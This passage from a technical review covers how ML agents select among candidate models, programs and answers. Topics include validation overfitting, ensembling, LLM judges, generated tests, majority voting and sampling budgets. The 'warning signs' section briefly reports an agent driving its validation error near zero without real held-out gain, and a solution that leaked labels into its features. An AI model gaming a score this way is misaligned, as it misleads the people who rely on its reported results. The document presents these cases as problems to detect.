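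If no extra labeled examples are available, the agent can retrain the finalists with new random seeds. This takes several full training runs per finalist and averages out the variation between runs, but not the luck of which examples are in the validation set. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes agents that improve a large recommendation system and use a similar check throughout the search. A candidate had to beat a "variance probe" from the same iteration by a fixed margin, chosen to exclude gains no larger than ordinary training variation. The agents accepted 325 changes this way. The developers treat these acceptances only as search decisions, so they tested the final model in a separate live experiment, where search volume rose by 0.23%.

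Re-scoring gains little when the finalists are about equally good. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents trained models and chose a checkpoint to submit. Claude Opus 5.5 tested its checkpoints on 56 reserved tasks in six rounds and submitted step 98 of 111. GPT-6.1 Sol used 26 reserved tasks to pick update 60 of 81. Claude Opus 5 submitted its last step, and its result was within noise of the others. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also gained little from making AIRA2's final choice on separate data, because its search scores were already reliable.

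### Re-selecting route planners on other maps

*Accelerating Dynamic Route Re-solving via Robust Solver Evolution in Automatic Heuristic Design* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes re-scoring part of an evolutionary search. The candidates are short programs, written by a language model, that guide the search for a short route through a set of stops. The method, ERDR, splits 50 randomly generated maps into two halves and runs new programs on one half. Whenever the population is due for an update, ERDR re-scores the programs competing for a place by running them on the other half. Those results determine which programs survive and which is the final winner.

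ERDR also favours programs whose running times are short and consistent. Ma and colleagues tested the winning programs by changing the remaining stops partway along a route, moving, adding or cancelling some. ERDR's programs re-planned the route on average 2.2 times as fast as four existing methods under one type of local search and 4.4 times as fast under another. Their average routes were at most about 2% longer.

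Re-selection accounts for only part of the speed-up. In an experiment with one of the four methods, re-planning took 1.12 to 1.32 times as long when only re-selection was removed, and 1.34 to 1.75 times as long when only the running-time criteria were removed. Splitting the maps evenly worked best, and re-selecting at every update or every second update worked better than doing it less often.

The search used the second half of the maps throughout to guide which solutions survived, so those maps were no longer unseen when they were used to pick the winner. The changed routes in the main test also came from the same 50 maps. A better test of generalization used six maps from a public library, on which two of the methods ran an average of 1.89 times as fast with ERDR as without it.

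### Averaging several candidates

Instead of picking one candidate, an agent can average the predictions of several. For numerical predictions judged by squared error, the benefit follows from an exact identity. If $K$ candidates predict $f_1,\dots,f_K$ for an example whose true value is $y$, and $\bar f$ is the average prediction, then

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(f_k-y)^2-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(f_k-\bar f)^2$$

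The last term measures how much the candidates disagree. Suppose the true value is 10 and two candidates predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10. The average prediction is 11, which has a squared error of 1, and the difference of 9 is the disagreement. Under squared error, averaging the predictions can't do worse than the expected result of picking a candidate at random, though it can do worse than the best candidate. Averaging helps most when the candidates are about equally good but make different mistakes, and hardly at all when they are near-copies.

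*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that designs its own way of combining candidates. It produces two solutions in parallel and proposes a first plan for merging them, such as a simple average. It then runs the merged program, looks at the validation score and proposes another plan. After five rounds, it submits the merged solution with the highest validation score.

Nam and colleagues compared this with simpler choices on the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and three runs per task:

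| Final step | Medal rate | Gold-medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| A single solution | 37.9% | 25.8% |
| The solution with the higher validation score | 42.4% | 28.8% |
| A simple average of predictions | 43.9% | 25.8% |
| The agent's own merging plan | 43.9% | 30.3% |

In 66 runs, either way of combining solutions won 29 medals (43.9%), while picking the solution with the higher score won 28 (42.4%). Each medal rate has a standard error of about 6 points. Combining solutions by the agent's own plan won three more golds than simple averaging. Nam and colleagues take this as evidence for their method, but differences this small could easily be chance.

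The medal rates may not carry over to other set-ups either. MLE-STAR with Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 63.6% in its developers' tests. Le, Le and colleagues (2026) reported 15% in *iML*, where they ran it in a different set-up for comparison with their own agent.

Averaging with equal weights leaves no weights to fit. If an agent instead chooses the weights by validation score, it can overfit them to the validation examples. *Q(D)O-ES* (2023) describes a version of the common greedy method that can add the same model to the ensemble more than once, so a model that fills three of ten places gets a weight of 30%.

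With little validation data, a single example can decide which candidate is chosen. In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020), the validation set had 200 examples, so each was worth half a percentage point of accuracy. Single examples separated competing ensembles, which often tied exactly. All the ensembling methods tested had larger drops in accuracy from validation to test. To make the choice less dependent on individual examples, the researchers drew a new random sample of the validation data at each step of the greedy selection. They also tried choosing by cross-entropy, which accounts for how confident each prediction is.

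More flexible weighting overfits more easily. *Regularized Neural Ensemblers* (2024) trains a neural network to set different model weights for each example, and randomly drops some of the models during training to keep the network from relying too heavily on any of them. A simple average of the top few candidates is safer unless the validation set is large. The agent should look for faulty candidates before averaging, since one with leaked labels can spoil the result.

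### Submitting more than one candidate

Some competitions let entrants nominate two final submissions and count whichever scores better on the test set. In the model with 20 candidates and 1,000 validation examples, submitting the top two would raise the expected result by about 0.3 points, nearly half of the selection gap. Toledo and colleagues found that three submissions would have given their agents most of the improvement possible with an oracle.

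The two submissions should be at risk of failing for different reasons. If the top candidate depends on a suspicious input variable, the best candidate without that variable is a more useful second submission than a near-copy of the top candidate, even if the near-copy scores slightly higher.

### Choosing what to run before there is a score

Training a candidate and getting its validation score can take hours, so an agent may want to judge candidates by their code and run only the most promising. Foster and colleagues built *Research Preference Models*, which use ordinary language models as judges, with no extra training. At each step the agent writes 15 candidates, and the judge compares them in a knockout tournament by reading their code and plans, along with earlier solutions and their scores. The agent then runs only the winner. Another version first gets about five minutes to run small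 pilot experiments, such as training on part of the data.

These are the results after 24 hours on 20 research tasks, on the scale where 1 is the best published result:

| How the agent chose among the 15 | Final result |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Judge that reads code | 0.711 |
| Judge that also runs pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Validation oracle | 0.748 |
| Test oracle | 0.759 |

The two oracles are the impractical ones described earlier, which run all 15 candidates at every step. The judge that only read code gave 42% of the improvement that the validation oracle gave, and adding pilot experiments raised this to 70%. Both judges took about 15 hours to match the result that random choice reached in 24. On a random task, a run with either judge beats a run without one about 59% of the time, but the improvement is only just statistically significant, since the 95% intervals start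 barely above 50%.

In a separate test, three leading language models compared pairs of candidates using the plans, the code and the search history. They picked the better one 65% to 67% of the time without running anything. Accuracy rose to 78.5% with five minutes of pilot experiments and to 84.0% with four hours. Pilots on the full dataset were more reliable than pilots on a sample of it.

The judges were less useful once the candidates had scores. In an appendix, Foster and colleagues asked the code-reading judge to pick the final solution from the two to ten candidates with the highest validation scores in a finished search. It did better than a random pick from the shortlist but worse than taking the highest validation score, and it fell further behind as the shortlist grew. The judge could see the validation scores, so reading the code must have led it to worse choices. There was also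 little room for improvement, because the harness used Hidden Consistent Evaluation and its scores were already close to the test scores. Foster and colleagues didn't try pilot experiments for the final choice.

Zheng and colleagues also found validation scores more useful than a model's judgment. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better of two solutions 61.5% of the time without running them, compared with 72.2% for validation scores. The model was given the task, the code and a written report on the dataset. In a test that varied these inputs, adding the report raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 61.3%. Accuracy was lower on longer lists. The model picked the best of five solutions 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

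In one case, from a competition to rate questions and answers, the choice was between a deep neural network and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Human judges preferred the network. The model predicted that the network would overfit because there were only about 5,500 training examples, and it chose LightGBM, which scored better. This is a good reason to check a model's complexity against the amount of data, but it's a single case. Across all pairs from that competition, the model chose correctly 64% of the time.

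Zheng and colleagues also built an agent, ForeAgent, that writes ten candidates at a time and runs the one the model ranks highest. On five tasks it beat 73.9% of human entrants on average, compared with 69.5% for AIDE. About four-fifths of that improvement came from the cactus competition, where a trivial difference in score can move an entrant many places in the rankings.

### Warning signs in a chosen solution

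None of these rules reliably rejects a candidate whose score is wrong, so the winner needs a separate check. A score that suddenly becomes nearly perfect deserves a close look. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32. Over 34 attempts, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a model the agent had never seen, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

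The jump can also end well below a perfect score. When Nam and colleagues switched off MLE-STAR's leakage checker on the Spaceship Titanic competition, one refinement raised validation accuracy from 81.9% to 86.8% but lowered test accuracy from 80.3% to 73.4%. The program had built input variables from the answer column, which the test file doesn't have. The checker is a language model that reads the data-preparation code before each run and corrects any leaks it finds. Rebuilding a solution from a short summary, as Bertran and colleagues did, can reveal that it trained on the validation examples.

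The winner's score is expected to drop somewhat on fresh data, by an average of 1.58 points in the example with 20 candidates. The agent should therefore give the runner-up the same re-test before rejecting the winner.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The score jumps to near-perfect | Leaked labels, a scoring bug or heavy reuse of a small validation set | Find the change that caused the jump, look for inputs built from the labels, and score the predictions with separate code on fresh examples |
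| The score vanishes with a new seed or split | Luck, or related examples on both sides of the old split | Retrain the winner and the runner-up with several seeds, on a new split that keeps related examples together, and compare their averages |
| The winner has its own validation code | An easier split or a different calculation of the metric | Retrain all finalists on one common split and score them with the same program |
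| The winner leads by only a few examples | Chance | Count the examples that only one finalist gets right, and treat a lead within one paired standard error as a tie |

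## Choosing among programs and answers when there are no validation labels

An agent that has to repair a program or answer a mathematics question has no labelled examples to score its candidates on. There is only one problem, and its answer is what the agent is looking for. The agent can still produce a hundred candidates, so it needs some other evidence for choosing one of them:

- **Visible tests.** A programming task often comes with a few example inputs and the correct outputs. The agent runs every candidate on them.
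- **Generated tests.** A language model reads the task and writes tests of its own.
- **Agreement.** The agent submits the answer that the most candidates gave, which is majority voting.
- **A judge.** A language model reads the candidates and scores them, or says which is best.

All of these make mistakes, unlike a proof checker. The most costly mistake is to accept a wrong candidate.

### The ceiling that an imperfect check sets

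Suppose that 10% of an agent's candidate programs are correct, that every correct one passes the tests, and that 5% of the wrong ones pass too. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 correct ones and 45 wrong ones will pass. If the agent submits the first program that passes, it will be right 100 times in 145, or 69% of the time. In general, if a share $p$ of candidates is correct and a share $f$ of the wrong ones passes, the first to pass is correct with probability

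$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that drawing more samples can't raise the probability that a candidate that passes the tests is correct, because each new candidate comes from the same model and faces the same tests. More attempts only make it more likely that at least one passes.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of success for a limited number of attempts. With $s = p+(1-p)f$ for the share of all candidates that pass, the chance of submitting a correct program after $N$ attempts is

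$$\frac{p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

| Attempts | Pool contains a correct program | Agent submits a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% |
| 30 | 96% | 68% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 69% |

Better tests or a better model would raise the ceiling. If only 1% of wrong programs passed the tests, the ceiling would be 92%. If instead 20% of candidates were correct and the tests were unchanged, it would be 83%.

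Stroebl and colleagues worry less about tests that reject correct programs, since the agent can keep sampling until a correct program passes. That holds if no wrong program ever passes. If some do, Iyengar's more general formula replaces $p$ with $\tau p$, where $\tau$ is the share of correct programs that pass. If the tests in the example rejected half of the correct programs, the ceiling would drop from 69% to 53%.

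Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They had the agent check its programs against the original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts would have done worse than a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison.

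Manual inspection of ten of the wrong programs that passed found ordinary mistakes. One program converted decimal numbers to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs.

Iyengar seems to find the opposite, that tests are less reliable for stronger models. On HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs from the small model Vicuna-7B passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two papers measure different rates. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that pass. A strong model's few errors can be hard to catch and still be rare among the programs that pass. If 90% of its programs are correct and 30% of the wrong ones pass,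 about 97% of the passing programs are correct, which sets the ceiling.

### When more attempts do harm

The formula describes one problem at a time, and problems differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's problems are easy, with 50% of candidates correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. The tests again pass every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones, and the agent submits nothing if no program passes:

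| Attempts per problem | Correct submissions | Wrong submissions | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.7% | 21.8 |
| 5 | 48.7% | 13.3% | 35.4 |
| Unlimited | 56.0% | 44.0% | 12.0 |

The agent solves the easy problems within a few attempts. After that, it is mostly working on hard problems, where a program that passes is probably wrong. If the penalty for a wrong submission equals the reward for a correct one, the agent should stop early, even if the attempts themselves carry no penalty.

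Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on HumanEval, using 200 attempts per task. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for each of the four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the relative harm was high enough, the best number was zero. The decline was much slower for some models than for others, and they found no intuitive reason for this.

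None of this applies to a benchmark that gives zero both for a wrong answer and for no answer. There the agent should always submit something, and a strict check can lower its score by leaving it with nothing to submit. Iyengar examined agents that made one attempt each at the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with a language model estimating whether each repair was correct. Submitting every repair solved 32.5% of the bugs, while submitting only those the model rated at 0.5 or higher solved 25.1%.

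### Visible tests, generated tests and judges on the same pools

*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) compared several selectors on the same pools of candidate programs. The model Qwen3.6-35B wrote five programs for each task in LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style programming problems. Hu repeated this with three random seeds, which gave 2,888 pools for the main comparison. The baseline is the first program in each pool, which is on average as good as a random pick.

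| How the program was chosen | Correct | Gain, points | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 72.3% | – | – |
| Judge from a different, smaller model | 74.3% | 2.0 | 17% |
| Generated tests | 75.0% | 2.7 | 23% |
| Judge from the same model family | 75.8% | 3.5 | 30% |
| Visible tests | 80.5% | 8.1 | 69% |
| Oracle | 84.1% | 11.7 | 100% |

The visible tests recovered more than twice as much of the headroom as anything else. Hu treats this result as an upper bound because the visible tests may overlap with the official tests that decide whether a program is correct, and Hu checked the overlap for only 50 tasks.

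The generated tests often had no effect. The model produced usable tests for 77% of the pools, and at least one program passed them in only 36%. Otherwise the selector fell back on the first sample. The tests were also often wrong. Their results matched the official results for 53% of the programs, compared with 93% for the visible tests. Accepting every program would have matched about 72% of the time, so many of the errors must have been correct programs that failed the generated tests. Stroebl and colleagues had used only tests written by people and left open how a model's own tests would do, and in Hu's experiment the model's tests did much worse.

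Selecting with generated tests replaced a wrong first sample with a correct program 80 times and a correct one with a wrong program only twice. The same-family judge made 199 good replacements and 98 bad ones. The judge scored 0.8 points higher than the generated tests, but the difference could be chance (95% interval −0.4 to 2.0). If replacing a correct program is worse than keeping a wrong one, the generated tests are the better choice.

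A selector that sometimes replaces correct answers with wrong ones can improve accuracy only if the pool gives it enough chances to correct wrong answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, all five answers were identical in 88% of Hu's 594 pools, and even a perfect selector would have gained only 3.0 points. The same-family judge corrected five answers and spoiled 15, so submitting the first answer every time would have been better.

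### Judges with good overall scores and poor choices

Developers often test a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across many responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge can do reasonably well on this test and still choose badly.

Suppose four responses to one prompt have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. An oracle picks the first. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. The same judge may correctly give low scores to all the responses to a harder prompt. That improves the overall correlation between its scores and true quality, but it doesn't help with choosing among responses to the same prompt.

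Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four responses per prompt. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scoring response recovered 21.0% of the headroom. Ties were a large part of the problem, since GPT-5 could use any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different ones, and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs.

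Five other judges, on a sample of 500 prompts, showed the same difference:

| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation, same prompt | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns nearly match, as the normal model of quality and luck predicts. A developer can therefore get a rough forecast of a judge's usefulness from its correlation within prompts, without simulating any selection. (The reference scores are themselves only a substitute for true quality, and newer models may judge better than these.)

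The measured correlation also depends on the choice of test responses. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response for each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the good responses apart.

Asking the judge to compare two responses directly can break ties. In a test on 7,000 pairs, this reduced GPT-5's ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of headroom recovered from 21% to 61%. The test included 500 easy pairs with an unhelpful response, which inflate both recovery figures. With four candidates, the benefit was less reliable. When the judge had to compare every pair and Landesberg accounted for the tokens used, comparisons did worse than separate scores.

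Another option is to ask more judges and accept a candidate if most of them approve it. Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges, comparing one call to a random judge with the majority verdict of nine such calls. On GPQA, using nine calls raised the share of correct submissions by 1.2 points with four candidates per question and by 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the extra calls made practically no difference.

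The judges often made the same mistakes on MATH-500, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most judges make. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. Extra calls raise the ceiling for a problem only if they increase the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones, but here the factors were 1.03 and 1.05, respectively.

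### Where voting works

Voting requires only answers that a program can compare, so it works without tests or a judge. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) compared voting with other selectors on pools of five answers from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. AIME is an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000.

| How the answer was chosen | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
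|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 79.2% | 93.9% | 67.7% |
| Judge that reads all five | 85.4% | 94.3% | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 88.1% | 95.3% | 70.1% |
| Oracle | 91.3% | 95.6% | 86.0% |
| Headroom recovered by voting | 74% | 85% | 13% |

Voting beat the judge and came close to the oracle on the mathematics problems, but it gained 2.4 of a possible 18.3 points on the science questions. Some of that possible gain comes from lucky guesses, which are common with four options and very unlikely on AIME.

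Voting didn't always score highest. With answers from Qwen3-30B on AIME 2025, a *reward model* (a model trained to score answers) beat it by 0.6 points, which is within the noise.

Komiyama and colleagues also used at least 80 answers per problem to estimate the results of voting with unlimited samples. Compared with a single answer, voting raised the accuracy of 11 models on AIME 2025 by 4 to 23 points. On GPQA-Diamond, six models gained 1 to 8 points.

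An agent can get most of this gain with few samples if it stops as soon as the answers clearly agree. On MATH-500, Komiyama and colleagues drew answers from GPT-OSS-20B until a statistical test could identify the most common one with confidence. Drawing an average of three answers per problem did as well as always drawing ten, and an average of about ten did as well as always drawing 100. Easy problems needed only a few answers, which left more of the budget for the others.

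### Why the popular answer can be wrong

With enough samples, voting succeeds if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong answer, even if it isn't a majority. On problem 13 of AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B gave the correct answer in only 17 of 85 attempts (20%), but that was still its most common answer, so voting chose it. On problem 22, Phi-4-reasoning was correct in 45 of 160 attempts (28%), but voting failed because one wrong answer was more common.

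On problem 22, a single attempt had a 28% chance of being right, but voting with unlimited samples has no chance, because more samples make the vote more certain to pick the most common answer, which is wrong here.

When attempts make random mistakes, the wrong answers scatter and the correct one stands out. But a misleading phrase or a tempting shortcut can lead most attempts to the same wrong answer, even across different models. On problem 15, neither GPT-OSS-20B nor Phi-4-reasoning was right in any of 245 attempts. The correct answer was 735, but both models most often answered 147, so treating agreement between models from different companies as confirmation would have been misleading.

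Iyengar found that models share many weaknesses. Across 128 competition mathematics problems, the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80. Llama-3-8B's average success rate was 27%. Voting raised this to about 43% and then stopped helping, although thousands of attempts included a correct answer for 98% of the problems.

A second model can still help if it fails on different problems. On AIME 2025, voting with unlimited samples reached 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B alone and 83.3% for Phi-4-reasoning alone. A weighted vote of the two reached 93.3%. The gain over GPT-OSS-20B is one problem out of 30, which is weak evidence. In a broader test, Komiyama and colleagues chose weights for 165 combinations of three models on the 2024 problems and tested them on the 2025 problems. The combination did at least as well as its best member in 64% of cases.

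### Agreement between programs

Voting is harder with programs, because two correct programs can look completely different, and a correct program can differ from a wrong one by a single character. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) tested a selector that favours programs resembling the others in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*. Ten models each wrote ten candidates per problem, and the selector picked ten of the 100. A problem counted as solved if any of the selected programs passed its tests.

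| How the ten were chosen | Defects4J (525 bugs) | LiveCodeBench (454 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the other candidates | 22–25 | 103–104 |
| One from each model | 97 | 169 |
| As different from each other as possible | up to 167 | up to 170 |
| Oracle, from all 100 | 205 | 185 |

On Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real Java projects, choosing by similarity solved about a quarter as many problems as taking one candidate from each model. Models often write similar programs that are wrong in the same way, and choosing by similarity favors these over the rarer correct ones. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call this the *popularity trap*. The models generated their candidates by beam search, which tends to produce near-copies and probably made the trap worse.

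The good results for varied candidates don't apply to an agent that can submit only one program. A varied shortlist is more likely to contain a correct program, but the agent still needs tests to identify it. Choosing ten different programs to test is sensible when the visible tests are slow to run, but without tests, variety gives no reason to prefer any one of the ten.

Comparing the programs' outputs is closer to real voting. The agent runs all candidates on the same inputs, groups those that give the same outputs, and submits one from the largest group. Hu cites MBR-Exec, an earlier method that selects programs by such agreement. Grouping by output puts equivalent programs together even when their code is very different, but it has the same weakness as voting on answers. If most candidates mishandle an empty list in the same way, the largest group will be wrong.

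### Deciding how much to sample and how much to check

The first few candidates usually bring most of the gain. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied 185 sets of scored answers, with a selector that submits the highest-scoring answer. In the median case, ten answers per question came within about 3 points of the best accuracy at any sample size.

Finding the exact best number of answers per question takes many samples, and picking the peak of a measured curve risks the winner's curse, since the highest point may be highest partly because of noise. Sarkar and Baichoo designed a more efficient way to measure the whole curve, but for 100 questions and up to 64 answers each, their method still needed 79,133 answers to estimate every point to within about 3 percentage points with 95% confidence.

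Iyengar instead runs a small pilot in which the models attempt problems with known answers, typically 8 to 64 times each. The pilot measures how often each model is right and how often the check accepts right and wrong answers. The success formula then predicts which combination of models, attempts and judge calls will do best within a budget. On new problems, a version of this method came within about 0.8 points of the best combination in every setting tested.

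Every fixed rule that Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points on at least one benchmark. Always making one judge call per candidate was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA. Always making nine lost 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA, because the extra calls used money that could have paid for more candidates. A new model needs a new pilot even if the tests stay the same, since its wrong answers may pass them more or less often than the old model's did.
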